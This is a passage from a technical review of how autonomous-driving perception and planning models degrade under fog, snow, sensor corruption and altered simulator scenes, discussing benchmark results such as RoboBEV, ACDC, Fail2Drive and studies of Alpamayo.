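The last column covers errors in correcting for the car's own motion, a fault unrelated to weather. A lidar takes a fraction of a second to complete a scan, and the car moves in the meantime, so software has to shift the points to compensate. Small errors in this correction degraded CenterPoint's performance far more than fog or snow did. However, the researchers chose the size of the errors and the thickness of the fog, so the ranking of the corruptions partly reflects those choices.

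On nuScenes, camera-only detectors lost more than 40 per cent of their clean scores overall, while detectors with lidar lost less than 20 per cent. Snow was especially damaging to the camera-only detectors. It barely affected the detectors with lidar on nuScenes, possibly because the dataset's training recordings include rain. On KITTI, an older dataset, simulated snow lowered every detector's score by more than 35 per cent.

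Kong and colleagues tested 34 lidar-only models under eight corruptions. They express each model's error under a corruption as a percentage of a baseline model's error, so a figure below 100 is better than the baseline. GFNet was one of the strongest newer models on clean scans. On SemanticKITTI, a dataset recorded with a 64-beam lidar, its error was 62 under motion blur and 199 under crosstalk, which is interference from other cars' lidars. On nuScenes, which has a sparser lidar, the pattern was reversed, with an error of 153 under motion blur and 45 under crosstalk. A manufacturer that changes its lidar can't assume the old robustness results still apply.

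How much perception degrades depends as much on the task as on the sensor. In *MSC-Bench*, a 2025 study of models that combine cameras with lidar, the six object detectors kept 72 to 83 per cent of their clean scores in snow, but the four map-building models kept only 20 to 24 per cent. Snow weakens the road's lidar echoes and covers the lane dividers and road edges that the map-building models have to find. The object detectors did worst under combined failures, such as lost camera frames together with missing lidar beams, which left them with 30 to 46 per cent of their clean scores.

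MSC-Bench also shows that testing only in lighter fog can miss a sharp drop in performance. The detectors' scores stayed fairly stable in fog with 300 and 150 metres of visibility, then dropped sharply at 50 metres. This is unsurprising because, under Koschmieder's law, an object 30 metres away keeps 55 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 150 metres but only 17 per cent when it is 50.

### Whether better models lost less

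Dong and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores generally had higher corrupted scores too, but did not necessarily lose a smaller share of their clean scores. CenterPoint lost 16 per cent of its clean score on average across the nuScenes corruptions, and PointPillars, a much weaker lidar detector, lost 15 per cent. Kong and colleagues likewise found that the share retained stayed flat or fell as clean scores rose.

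The camera models in RoboBEV give the clearest examples. For this benchmark, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 30 camera models and three that combine cameras with lidar, under eight image corruptions at three severities. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1 with the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The average corrupted score is again the clean score times the share retained:

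| Camera model | Clean score | Share retained | Average corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 71% | 0.30 |
| Sparse4D | 0.54 | 55% | 0.30 |
| SOLOFusion, short history | 0.39 | 61% | 0.24 |
| SOLOFusion, long history | 0.49 | 64% | 0.31 |

Sparse4D scores 0.12 higher than DETR3D in the clean condition but no higher under corruption. The two versions of SOLOFusion differ in how many earlier frames they use, and the version that uses more scores 0.09 higher in the clean condition and 0.07 higher under corruption. Most of that gain carries over, perhaps because earlier frames can fill in what a damaged one lacks. Whether a clean gain carries over therefore seems to depend more on how the developer achieved it than on its size.

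An average score across corruptions can hide a severe failure in one of them. The smaller version of BEVerse scores 0.47 on clean data, above DETR3D's 0.42, but in artificial darkness it falls to 0.06 while DETR3D keeps 0.28. BEVerse first estimates the distance of each part of the image, then uses those estimates to place objects around the car. Xie and colleagues found that models of this kind tended to fail badly in snow and darkness when their distance estimates were very inaccurate.

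### Real bad weather

Artificial corruptions may not represent real weather well, so results from real photographs are an important check. For the *ACDC* dataset, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) photographed Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Annotators assigned the pixels of 4,006 images to 19 categories such as road, person and car, using a clear-weather photograph of each place to help label areas that the weather had made unreadable. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and label overlap divided by the total area that either covers, calculated for each category and then averaged.

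HRNet, a leading segmentation model at the time, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, the clear daytime dataset on which it had trained. The same network, still trained only on Cityscapes, scored 35.3 on ACDC:

| Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Training on ACDC recovered most of the loss, so the photographs evidently still held a good deal of information that the clear-weather model had not learned to use. Some of the improvement must come from adapting to Swiss roads and a different camera rather than to the weather. Night remained the hardest condition even after training. Learning from bad-weather images did not reduce performance in clear weather; an HRNet trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

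The ranking of models also changed. When the networks were trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet did worse on ACDC than RefineNet, DeepLabv2 and DeepLabv3+. When all four were trained on ACDC, HRNet did best. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet had enough capacity to fit the peculiarities of Cityscapes too closely. Picking a network by its clear-weather score would have worked only if the developer then trained it on bad-weather images.

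Even when trained separately for each condition, DeepLabv3+ still had some weaknesses consistent with the physics. It recognised people worst in fog, scoring 54, compared with 67 to 78 in the other conditions. Distant people occupy few pixels, and fog removes what little contrast they have. In snow, the network was most likely to confuse the road with the pavement.

These scores are five years old, but newer work on simulated fog supports the main lesson. Panwar and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to render about 660 driving scenes, each in clear air and in fog with 165, 100 and 50 metres of visibility. Detectors trained on foggy images did better than detectors trained on clear images and given fog-free reconstructions. Standard measures of image quality also poorly predicted how much a reconstruction would help, so an image that looks cleaner to an engineer may not improve detection.

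### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

Engineers usually address these failures by combining data from several kinds of sensor, which they call sensor fusion. This makes sense because lidar works in the dark, radar works in fog, and a camera can read signs that neither of them can. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every fog density. However, they did not add fog effects to the radar data, which is physically justified, so the experiment could not have revealed any weakness radar has in fog.

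Sensor fusion does help when one sensor fails and the others stay clean. Xie and colleagues corrupted BEVFusion's camera images but left its lidar data intact. The fused model scored higher than the lidar-only version, which scored 0.693, under most of the corruptions. With dark images, however, the fused model scored 0.679, slightly worse than lidar alone.

Losing the lidar was much worse. Removing every lidar point outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car cut BEVFusion's mean average precision from 0.685 to 0.079. Its cameras were still working, and a version trained with cameras alone scores 0.356. The images therefore contained enough information for a far better result, but the fused model had come to rely on the lidar during training and could not use the images by themselves. TransFusion, which has a different fusion design, fell from 0.645 to 0.034. With no lidar points at all,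 none of the fused models worked.

Fused detectors differ in how much they depend on each sensor. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, noisy images lowered TransFusion's score by 2.5 per cent and FUTR3D's by 12.9 per cent. With the motion-correction error, which distorts the lidar points, FUTR3D scored 31.9 and TransFusion 9.0. CenterPoint, which has no cameras, scored 11.0 in the same test, so TransFusion's cameras gave it no advantage there.

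Weather can also degrade several sensors at once. On KITTI, simulated snow reduced the score of Focals Conv, which fuses camera and lidar data, from 85.9 to 34.8, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN fell from 84.4 to 52.4. The corrupted images made the fused detector worse than one without cameras. On nuScenes, however, the fused detector BEVFusion still outscored the lidar-only CenterPoint in snow, 62.8 to 55.9. This may be partly because the nuScenes training data include some bad weather.

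Engineers sometimes justify sensor fusion by multiplying failure rates, but this can overstate its benefit in dense fog, which degrades cameras and lidar at the same time. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in a hundred in clear weather, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in ten thousand. If fog causes each to miss half of the pedestrians, both will miss at least a quarter of them, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Adding radar is the most promising solution, but RoboBEV, MSC-Bench and the study by Dong and colleagues all left it out, so there is much less evidence for combining all three sensors than for combining cameras with lidar.

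### Detecting poor visibility

A system that combines sensors should rely less on any sensor that the weather has degraded, and a car has to respond when visibility drops below the limits of its operational design domain. Both depend on detecting that the view is poor. US regulators have examined this ability in Tesla's cars, but ordinary detection scores do not measure it.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested this in 2021 by requiring a confidence value for every pixel and rewarding low confidence in areas that annotators could not read without the clear-weather photograph. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with its own confidence values, which was worse than the 70.0 it scored when the researchers set its confidence to 100 per cent everywhere. With perfect knowledge of the unreadable areas, it would have scored 73.3.

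A more recent test covers vision-language models, which accept images and answer in text. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real drives, including drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow. Some questions ask whether a given object is fully, partly or not at all observable in the camera, lidar or radar data. Others ask which sensor gives the most reliable view, where the danger lies, what a cautious driver would do, or whether a proposed path is safe. These are the percentages of correct answers for three models that had not trained on the benchmark:

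| Model | What the sensors can observe | Cautious action | Safety of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

The models nearly always chose the cautious action, but a model could do that without using the images, by choosing it every time. They were much worse at judging what each sensor could observe and which path was safe. Braking for every patch of mist does not solve the problem if the car still can't tell a safe path from a dangerous one.

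The exact percentages call for some caution, partly because the models received the lidar and radar data as top-down images, a format most of them had probably rarely seen. Alpamayo correctly answered questions about what radar could observe less than 4 per cent of the time, far below what guessing should achieve, so it probably had trouble with the questions themselves. Human annotators checked the labels and questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped refine them, which may have given it an advantage. Worse weather did not always reduce accuracy. GPT-5 correctly judged what a sensor could observe 40 per cent of the time in normal weather and 54 per cent in sleet.

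Yan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, first on normal weather and later on bad weather. Its score for judging what the sensors could observe rose from 55.0 after the first stage to 65.3 after the second. Training can therefore improve this skill to some degree, at least for the same kind of question from the same dataset.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) measured how image corruption affects calibration. Five models, each with at most about ten billion parameters, answered questions about driving scenes from four datasets. The images were either clean or altered to simulate glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens.

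Besides accuracy, they report three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 per cent confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum and a right one adds 0.01. The third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. The uncertainty score used here also reflects how much the answer depends on the relevant parts of the image.

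Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of questions about objects, numbers and directions. In each cell, the first figure is for clean images and the second for images with glare, all in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 67.0 → 60.0 | 49.5 → 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 63.5 → 55.1 | 54.7 → 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 64.7 → 52.1 | 29.5 → 40.4 |
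| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 19.1 → 21.9 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 61.6 → 54.9 | 23.8 → 22.0 |

DriveFusionQA, a model made for driving questions, had slightly better accuracy and calibration error under glare. But its uncertainty became less useful for identifying wrong answers, which a safety system would need to do. On another dataset, taken from French driving-theory tests, accuracy hardly changed under any corruption. Many of those questions probably depend on knowledge of traffic rules as much as on the picture, so steady accuracy there is weak evidence of good vision.

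Higher accuracy did not reliably come with better calibration. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's own attention to emphasise relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the driving-theory questions by about seven points on both clean and corrupted images, but all three confidence measures got worse.

Qwen's accuracy fell from 42 per cent on clean images to 30 per cent under glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, as its very large calibration error suggests, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus that error, or about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent under glare. In that case, a rule that told the car to slow down whenever average confidence fell below 80 per cent would not have responded to the glare.

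## How planners fail when the input is degraded or the scene is altered

Fog and snow lower perception scores, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean equally worse driving, because perception and planning can fail separately. Average precision counts a missed parked car on the far side of a square the same as one in the self-driving car's own lane, but only the second miss is likely to cause a crash.

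### Which perception errors change the plan

In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) work out which errors matter to a planner that picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the outcome would be. In one of their examples, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a six-metre road, and a traffic cone stands somewhere on a line across it. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 in either case. The cone is two to three metres left of centre, so the car should drive on. But perception places it within a metre of the centre, where the car would hit it, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

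Now suppose perception had placed the cone two to three metres to the right. The error would be about five metres instead of two, but the plan would not change, because the car clears the cone on either side.

Li and Yang generalise this by treating the true state of the road and the perceived one as probability distributions. They split the difference between the two, Δμ, into a planning-critical part and a planning-invariant part:

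Δμ = Δμ∥ + Δμ⊥, with Δμ∥ = (⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ / ‖ΔU‖²) × ΔU

ΔU is the difference between the utilities of two actions in each state, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two functions state by state and summing the results. In the first version of the example, ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ is −10, which moves the preference for driving on from +5 to −5. In the second version it is 0, so the whole error is planning-invariant. Even a planning-critical error changes the action only if it is large enough to reverse the order of the utilities.

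The size of a change in the path is also a poor guide to danger. Li and Yang point out that detecting a cone that isn't there may force the car into a long but harmless detour, while a small error in a real cone's position may barely change the path and leave the car on course to hit it. Passing an obstacle on the left may be as safe as passing it on the right, although the two paths are far apart.

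This analysis applies to planners with an explicit utility function. Planners that learn by imitating human drivers have none, and they may react badly to errors that ought to be harmless. *EMPERROR* (2024) tested such a planner by simulating the typical mistakes of three camera-based detectors, and found that even minor, plausible ones could produce unsafe plans.

### A driving model under noise, fog and darkness

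Fog was only one of the corruptions that Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied to Alpamayo R1's camera images. They also darkened the images to 40 per cent of their brightness, brightened them to 160 per cent, and added random noise at four strengths. The weakest noise, σ = 10, is typical of an ordinary camera sensor, and the strongest, σ = 70, imitates severe amplification in low light. For every drive, they compared the plan made from the corrupted images with the recorded path and with the plan the model had made from the clean images:

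| Corruption | Mean distance from recorded path | Explanation changed | Plan shifted by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
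| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Even the strongest noise raised the mean error (second column) by only 15 per cent, and the model remained far better than the rule that continues straight ahead. The same noise shifted 70.6 per cent of the plans by more than five metres (last column). Priyadershi and Frtunikj's definition of the distance does not support their claim that this is enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed.

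They measure the shift as the norm of the difference between two whole paths:

shift = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where d₁ to d₆₄ are the distances between the two plans at each of the 64 points. If the plans are equally far apart at every point, the shift is √64 = 8 times that distance, so the five-metre threshold corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. If the plans start together and drift apart steadily, they end about 1.1 metres apart. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds, so it would cross the threshold merely by planning to drive 1.1 per cent faster.

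The published figures confirm that the shift can't be an average distance per point. Two plans can't be further apart at any point than the sum of their distances from the recorded path, so the clean and corrupted plans can be at most about 2.0 + 2.1 = 4.1 metres apart per point on average. But the average shift over all the corrupted drives is about 10 metres. Dividing that by eight gives 1.3 metres per point, which is within the limit.

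A shift of 0.6 metres can still matter, particularly if it takes the car towards a row of parked vehicles. But the measure doesn't distinguish a sideways shift from a change of speed, or a worse plan from an equally good one. Since the mean error hardly rose, many of the shifted plans must have been about as close to the recorded path as the originals.

The increase in error varied with the traffic situation. Under the strongest noise, error rose by 0.36 metres at stop signals and 0.34 metres when the car was following another vehicle, but by 0.14 metres when it was passing something. Vehicle following had the lowest error in the clean condition, 1.75 metres, so a developer who used the clean errors to prioritise improvements to the model would have put it last.

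### How much would have changed anyway

Noise at σ = 10 had no detectable effect on the mean error (p = 0.64), yet 18.1 per cent of the explanations changed and 18.8 per cent of the plans crossed the five-metre threshold. The figures for light fog are almost the same. The model's outputs therefore seem to change in nearly a fifth of cases after almost any alteration of its images, however harmless.

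This is plausible because the model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, so identical images give identical output. But a tiny change in the pixels shifts the probabilities, and a single different word can change the rest of the sentence. They count an explanation as changed if even one word differs, but most of the changes were more than rephrasing, since 98.9 per cent altered an action word or an object. In one case, an explanation about keeping a distance from the vehicle in front became one about keeping to the lane because nothing needed attention.

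The study did not rerun the clean images with a different seed, which would have measured this instability directly. The weakest noise can serve as a rough substitute if it is assumed to be harmless. Compared with that baseline, the share of explanations that changed was about 16 percentage points higher in dense fog and about 35 points higher under the strongest noise. These effects are considerably smaller than the 34 and 53 per cent in the table.

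The mean errors also vary between experiments. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the same corruptions again when they studied what the explanations contribute. The error at σ = 30 fell from 2.07 metres in the first experiment to 1.97 in the second, below the 2.01 metres measured on clean images in the second experiment. The effect of dense fog was similar in both experiments, at 0.09 and 0.08 metres, and the strongest noise clearly increased the error in both, by 0.30 and 0.22 metres. The smaller differences in the table are too uncertain to rank light fog against brightness or darkness.

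### Changed explanations and changed paths

The plan shifted by an average of 4.1 metres (roughly 0.5 metres per point) when the explanation stayed the same word for word, and by 21.8 metres (roughly 2.7 metres per point) when it changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a changed explanation could serve as a warning that the path is unreliable.

They support this with a correlation of 0.99 between the rate of changed explanations and the size of the shift. But that figure is based on eight averages, one for each corruption, and averages of any two quantities that grow with the strength of the corruption would correlate closely. Across the 15,968 individual cases the correlation is 0.53, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in the shift.

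When used as an alarm, a change in the explanation detected 65 per cent of the shifts above five metres and gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of the remaining cases. At the strongest noise, 85 per cent of the alarms were correct, but 71 per cent of all plans exceeded the five-metre threshold at that level, so random alarms would have been correct 71 per cent of the time. The alarm also requires a clean image of the same moment for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the explanations from successive moments instead, but have not yet tested this.

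The explanation and the path could change together without one causing the other. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo computes a path with a separate decoder, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step using the language network's stored internal state. That state covers the images and the car's recent motion as well as the explanation, so noisy images can disturb both outputs independently. Also, if the decoder draws its starting noise from the same random sequence as the words, an explanation that is one word longer gives it a different starting point, and the path may change for reasons unrelated to the road. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that the developers used reinforcement learning to make the model's explanations agree with its actions, so some association is expected anyway.

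Two experiments intervened on the explanation or the image, which gives stronger evidence about causes than a correlation does. Priyadershi and Frtunikj prevented the model from writing an explanation by limiting it to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its average error over clean and corrupted images rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so writing the explanation appears to help the planner. But the benefit was 0.30 metres both on clean images and at the strongest noise, so explanations did little to protect the planner against noise specifically. The model had also learned to plan after writing an explanation, so the one-token limit put it in an unfamiliar situation.

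In the other experiment, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) altered the content of the images given to a later version, Alpamayo 1.5. The explanation sometimes changed while the path stayed about the same. In the earlier study, plans under the strongest noise shifted by 8.6 metres on average even when the explanation did not change. So although a changed explanation is a useful warning, checking for one will miss some changes in the path.

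Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tried to clean up the corrupted images with six standard filters. The filters reduced an average shift of about 22 metres by 0.3 to 0.7 metres, which was not statistically significant. They seemed to help where the shift had been large, reducing it by 9.8 metres, and to do harm where it had been small, increasing it by 7.9 metres. That pattern could arise even if the filters did nothing useful, because plans selected for an unusually large shift will tend to show a smaller one on a second try, and those selected for a small shift will tend to show a larger one. Methods that adapt the model itself to its new input look more promising. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an average recovery rate of 36 per cent for displacement error under severe noise. In the RoboDriveVLM benchmark, corrupted text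 prompts also disrupted driving models.

### From recordings to a moving car

An open-loop test can't show whether a shifted plan would end in a collision. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this on a public street. They drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 kilometres an hour along a narrow road with parked cars and no lane markings, while software corrupted the live data between the sensors and one of two driving systems. One was a small neural network that steers directly from a camera image. The other was a modular system that groups lidar points into obstacles and plans a path around them. The team first measured the effect of 72 corruptions on recordings from the same street, then road-tested those the car's computer could apply fast enough.

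Results on the recordings only roughly predicted failures on the road. For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failure rate on the road was 0.56, but none of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two of the five worst cases were the same in both.

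Larger detection losses did not always lead to worse driving. Randomly thinning out the lidar points reduced detections by about 26 per cent on average, yet the car completed the route even at the highest setting. Adding uniform noise to the points reduced detections by less than 6 per cent, but one run ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. The average share of nearby vehicles detected stayed at 94 per cent or more in the runs that succeeded. But Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly vanish and reappear between frames, which may have kept the planner from settling on a stable path. A few missed frames hardly affect the average, but they can matter a great deal if the car is about to pass a parked van.

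They also tested the camera network in real conditions, with three runs in each. It completed all three runs in normal weather, one of three on a wet road, and none of the nine with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. A version with additional training on corrupted images completed every run. The original network was a simple design trained on the same street, so its failure rate is weak evidence about modern systems. But the results show that a network can complete every run in clean conditions and none under glare. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) also observes that improvements in open-loop tests often do not make closed-loop driving safer.

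### Clear view, altered road

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) alters the road scene but not the sensors. Its closed-loop benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, such as roadworks in the car's lane. The other has the same location and traffic but changes one thing, so a difference in scores can be attributed to that change. The benchmark includes 17 kinds of altered situation. Seven learned models drove all the routes, with three random seeds each.

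The combined score in this table is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is low if either is low.

| Model | Input | Success, clean → altered | Combined score, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 |
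| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% → 46.0% | 52.5 → 48.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% → 27.6% | 41.2 → 33.9 |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% → 31.4% | 30.3 → 27.5 |

Success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms. The models completed about 63 per cent of the clean routes without an infraction and 48 per cent of the altered ones. The altered routes could still be completed, because a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's internal data, and that the researchers had extended to handle the new situations, succeeded on 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 97.0 per cent of the clean routes.

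How much a model lost depended heavily on what the alteration required it to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues break the results down for the four strongest models:

| What the altered scene calls for | Example | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual manoeuvre | Staying behind pedestrians who walk in the lane | 53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | Roadworks without the warning sign | 33.6% |
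| Braking for something unfamiliar | A deer crossing the road | 7.2% |
| Carrying on as usual | Roadworks in the next lane | Small |

### What the planners had learned instead

The roadworks show most clearly that the models had learned to change lanes in response to a particular cue, which was not the same for all of them. CARLA's standard roadworks have a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. When they removed the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo from 76 to 56. The obstruction was still there in each case, and relying on a single cue led to collisions. An image classifier that labels any animal on grass a cow relies on the same kind of shortcut.

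The models did even worse with obstacles they had never encountered. All four scored between 11 and 23 when they had to steer around them, although the obstacles were large and plainly visible. Many of the obstacles came from the same collection of 3D assets as CARLA's standard objects, so an unfamiliar visual style can't be the whole explanation.

Some of these failures began in perception. In one case, TransFuser++ did not detect an obstacle that was obvious in the lidar data. In another, however, it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed. Perception can also fail without consequences. When cars were parked at odd angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often perceived them at the usual angle but sometimes got past anyway. In Li and Yang's terms, that error was planning-invariant.

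The unusual manoeuvres were the hardest for all four models. With a group of pedestrians walking along the lane, SimLingo's combined score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit somebody on 87 per cent of the routes. It slowed down, but its text output often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. The most extreme test put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. Every model's score fell from nearly 100 to 0. The photograph could explain why a camera-only model failed, but TransFuser++ also had lidar data showing a solid surface.

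The opposite mistake, reacting to something irrelevant, was less common. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because a small object in that position resembled a traffic cone. Both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10 per cent slower on routes altered in this way. Neither behaviour lowers the score much, but an unnecessary swerve can put a car in the path of oncoming traffic.

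### Why better perception would not be enough

The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the true positions of the objects around it, so it does not have to perceive anything. On the clean routes this helped it get the highest combined score, 5.6 points above TransFuser++, which uses camera and lidar data. On the altered routes it scored 2.7 points below TransFuser++, and its 25 per cent drop was the largest of the seven. Better detection could not have prevented this, because the planner already had the right positions and used them badly. A richer description of the scene might still have helped, since a list of objects doesn't directly show where the road is free.

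A planner may also learn mistakes from the driver whose demonstrations it was trained on. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) used Fail2Drive's software to place a vending machine at the edge of the lane, about half a metre or slightly more into it, leaving enough room to pass. The rule-based driver hit the machine in all 36 runs, despite having access to the simulator's data. Two newer models trained on this driver's demonstrations, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, also hit it every time. In all but three runs, TransFuser++ either passed cleanly or did not proceed.

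*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of improvement more directly. With its weights fixed throughout, the driving model AutoMoT succeeded on 39 of 62 Bench2Drive routes by itself and on 41 with an added perception module and safety filter. Adding programmed skills for tasks such as merging and getting around obstacles raised that to 60. The researchers had refined those skills on Bench2Drive routes, so 60 probably overstates their benefit, but the small gain from perception and filtering alone fits what happened to PlanT 2.0.

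### Stopping at a blocked road

Fail2Drive found that cars failed to stop for the wall, the pedestrians and a road completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales. On the blocked road, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5 per cent. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop of the four, at 26.7 per cent, but did not stop reliably.

Bulat and colleagues examined this failure in more detail by parking two cars on opposite sides of a road and moving them closer together in twelve steps, until no gap remained. At the four narrowest settings, where the car should not have tried to pass, TransFuser++ and TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped, and BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. Since TransFuser++ stopped here but failed in Fail2Drive, its response seems to depend on what blocks the road and how the scene is arranged.

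Stopping for parked cars also did not predict waiting for moving ones. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, each model met 29 gaps that were too short to cross safely, whether the car started from a standstill or was already rolling. The rule-based driver waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at six and BridgeDrive at three. The other learned models, including TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, never waited. These figures depend on the half-second safety margin the researchers chose, but when they varied it, the learned models at the bottom of the ranking stayed there.

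Bulat and colleagues also tested whether the type of object matters when its position stays the same. They put 14 objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about eight metres free. TFv6 did not pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the other twelve objects every time. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed all 14 objects. Four failures in 42 runs are weak evidence, but a planner that measured free space should treat a plastic chair the same as a plastic table.

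### What did carry over

Despite these failures, the models ranked in nearly the same order on Fail2Drive's clean and altered scenes. By combined score, TransFuser++ moved from third place to first, and the other six models kept their relative order. The clean scores were therefore enough to identify the weak models.

The clean scores were much less useful for choosing among the strong planners. The top four spanned 14 points on the clean routes and only 6 on the altered ones. SimLingo's success rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than HiP-AD's on the clean routes but 1.7 points lower on the altered ones. The model in *RoG-DAgger* (2026) learned partly from situations that its own driving had led to, shortly before something went wrong. It performed about as well as SimLingo on Fail2Drive's clean routes, but its success rate on the altered ones was about 11 percentage points higher, and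 it slowed down and stopped at the blocked road.

Newer models also do better on both kinds of route. Huang and colleagues report that BridgeDrive has a combined score of 93.3 on the clean routes and 78.3 on the altered ones, well above all seven of the original models. It is a better driver in both conditions, like system B, but its relative drop when the scene changes is 16 per cent, almost exactly the average of the original seven.

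The small loss in situations that required only braking is also encouraging, because braking is often the safest response to something unfamiliar. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ still stopped at signs partly covered by snow or stickers. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of the routes, but mainly because it stopped too far from the line. Animals with long, upright legs, such as deer, were more likely than pigs or crocodiles to make TransFuser++ and HiP-AD react as they would to a pedestrian. However, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, took the right of way.

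All the results from Fail2Drive and its successors come from a simulator with only moderately realistic images, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that they transfer to real roads. A model trained on CARLA can easily memorise its one standard type of roadworks, whereas recordings from real streets contain many types, so the shortcuts may be weaker in commercial systems. CARLA also adds some randomness. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one situation five times with the same model and the same seed, the driving scores included 53.7 and 32.2. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of situation, with only about six pairs for each, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The fall from 100 to 0 when the cones disappeared is much harder to explain by chance.

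## What changes when a system moves to another region

The altered scenes in Fail2Drive would be unusual almost anywhere, but a system moved to a new country may have trouble with streets that local drivers find ordinary. Regional variation, the distribution shift that comes from driving in a new place, has at least five parts, which cause different kinds of failure.

### How regions differ

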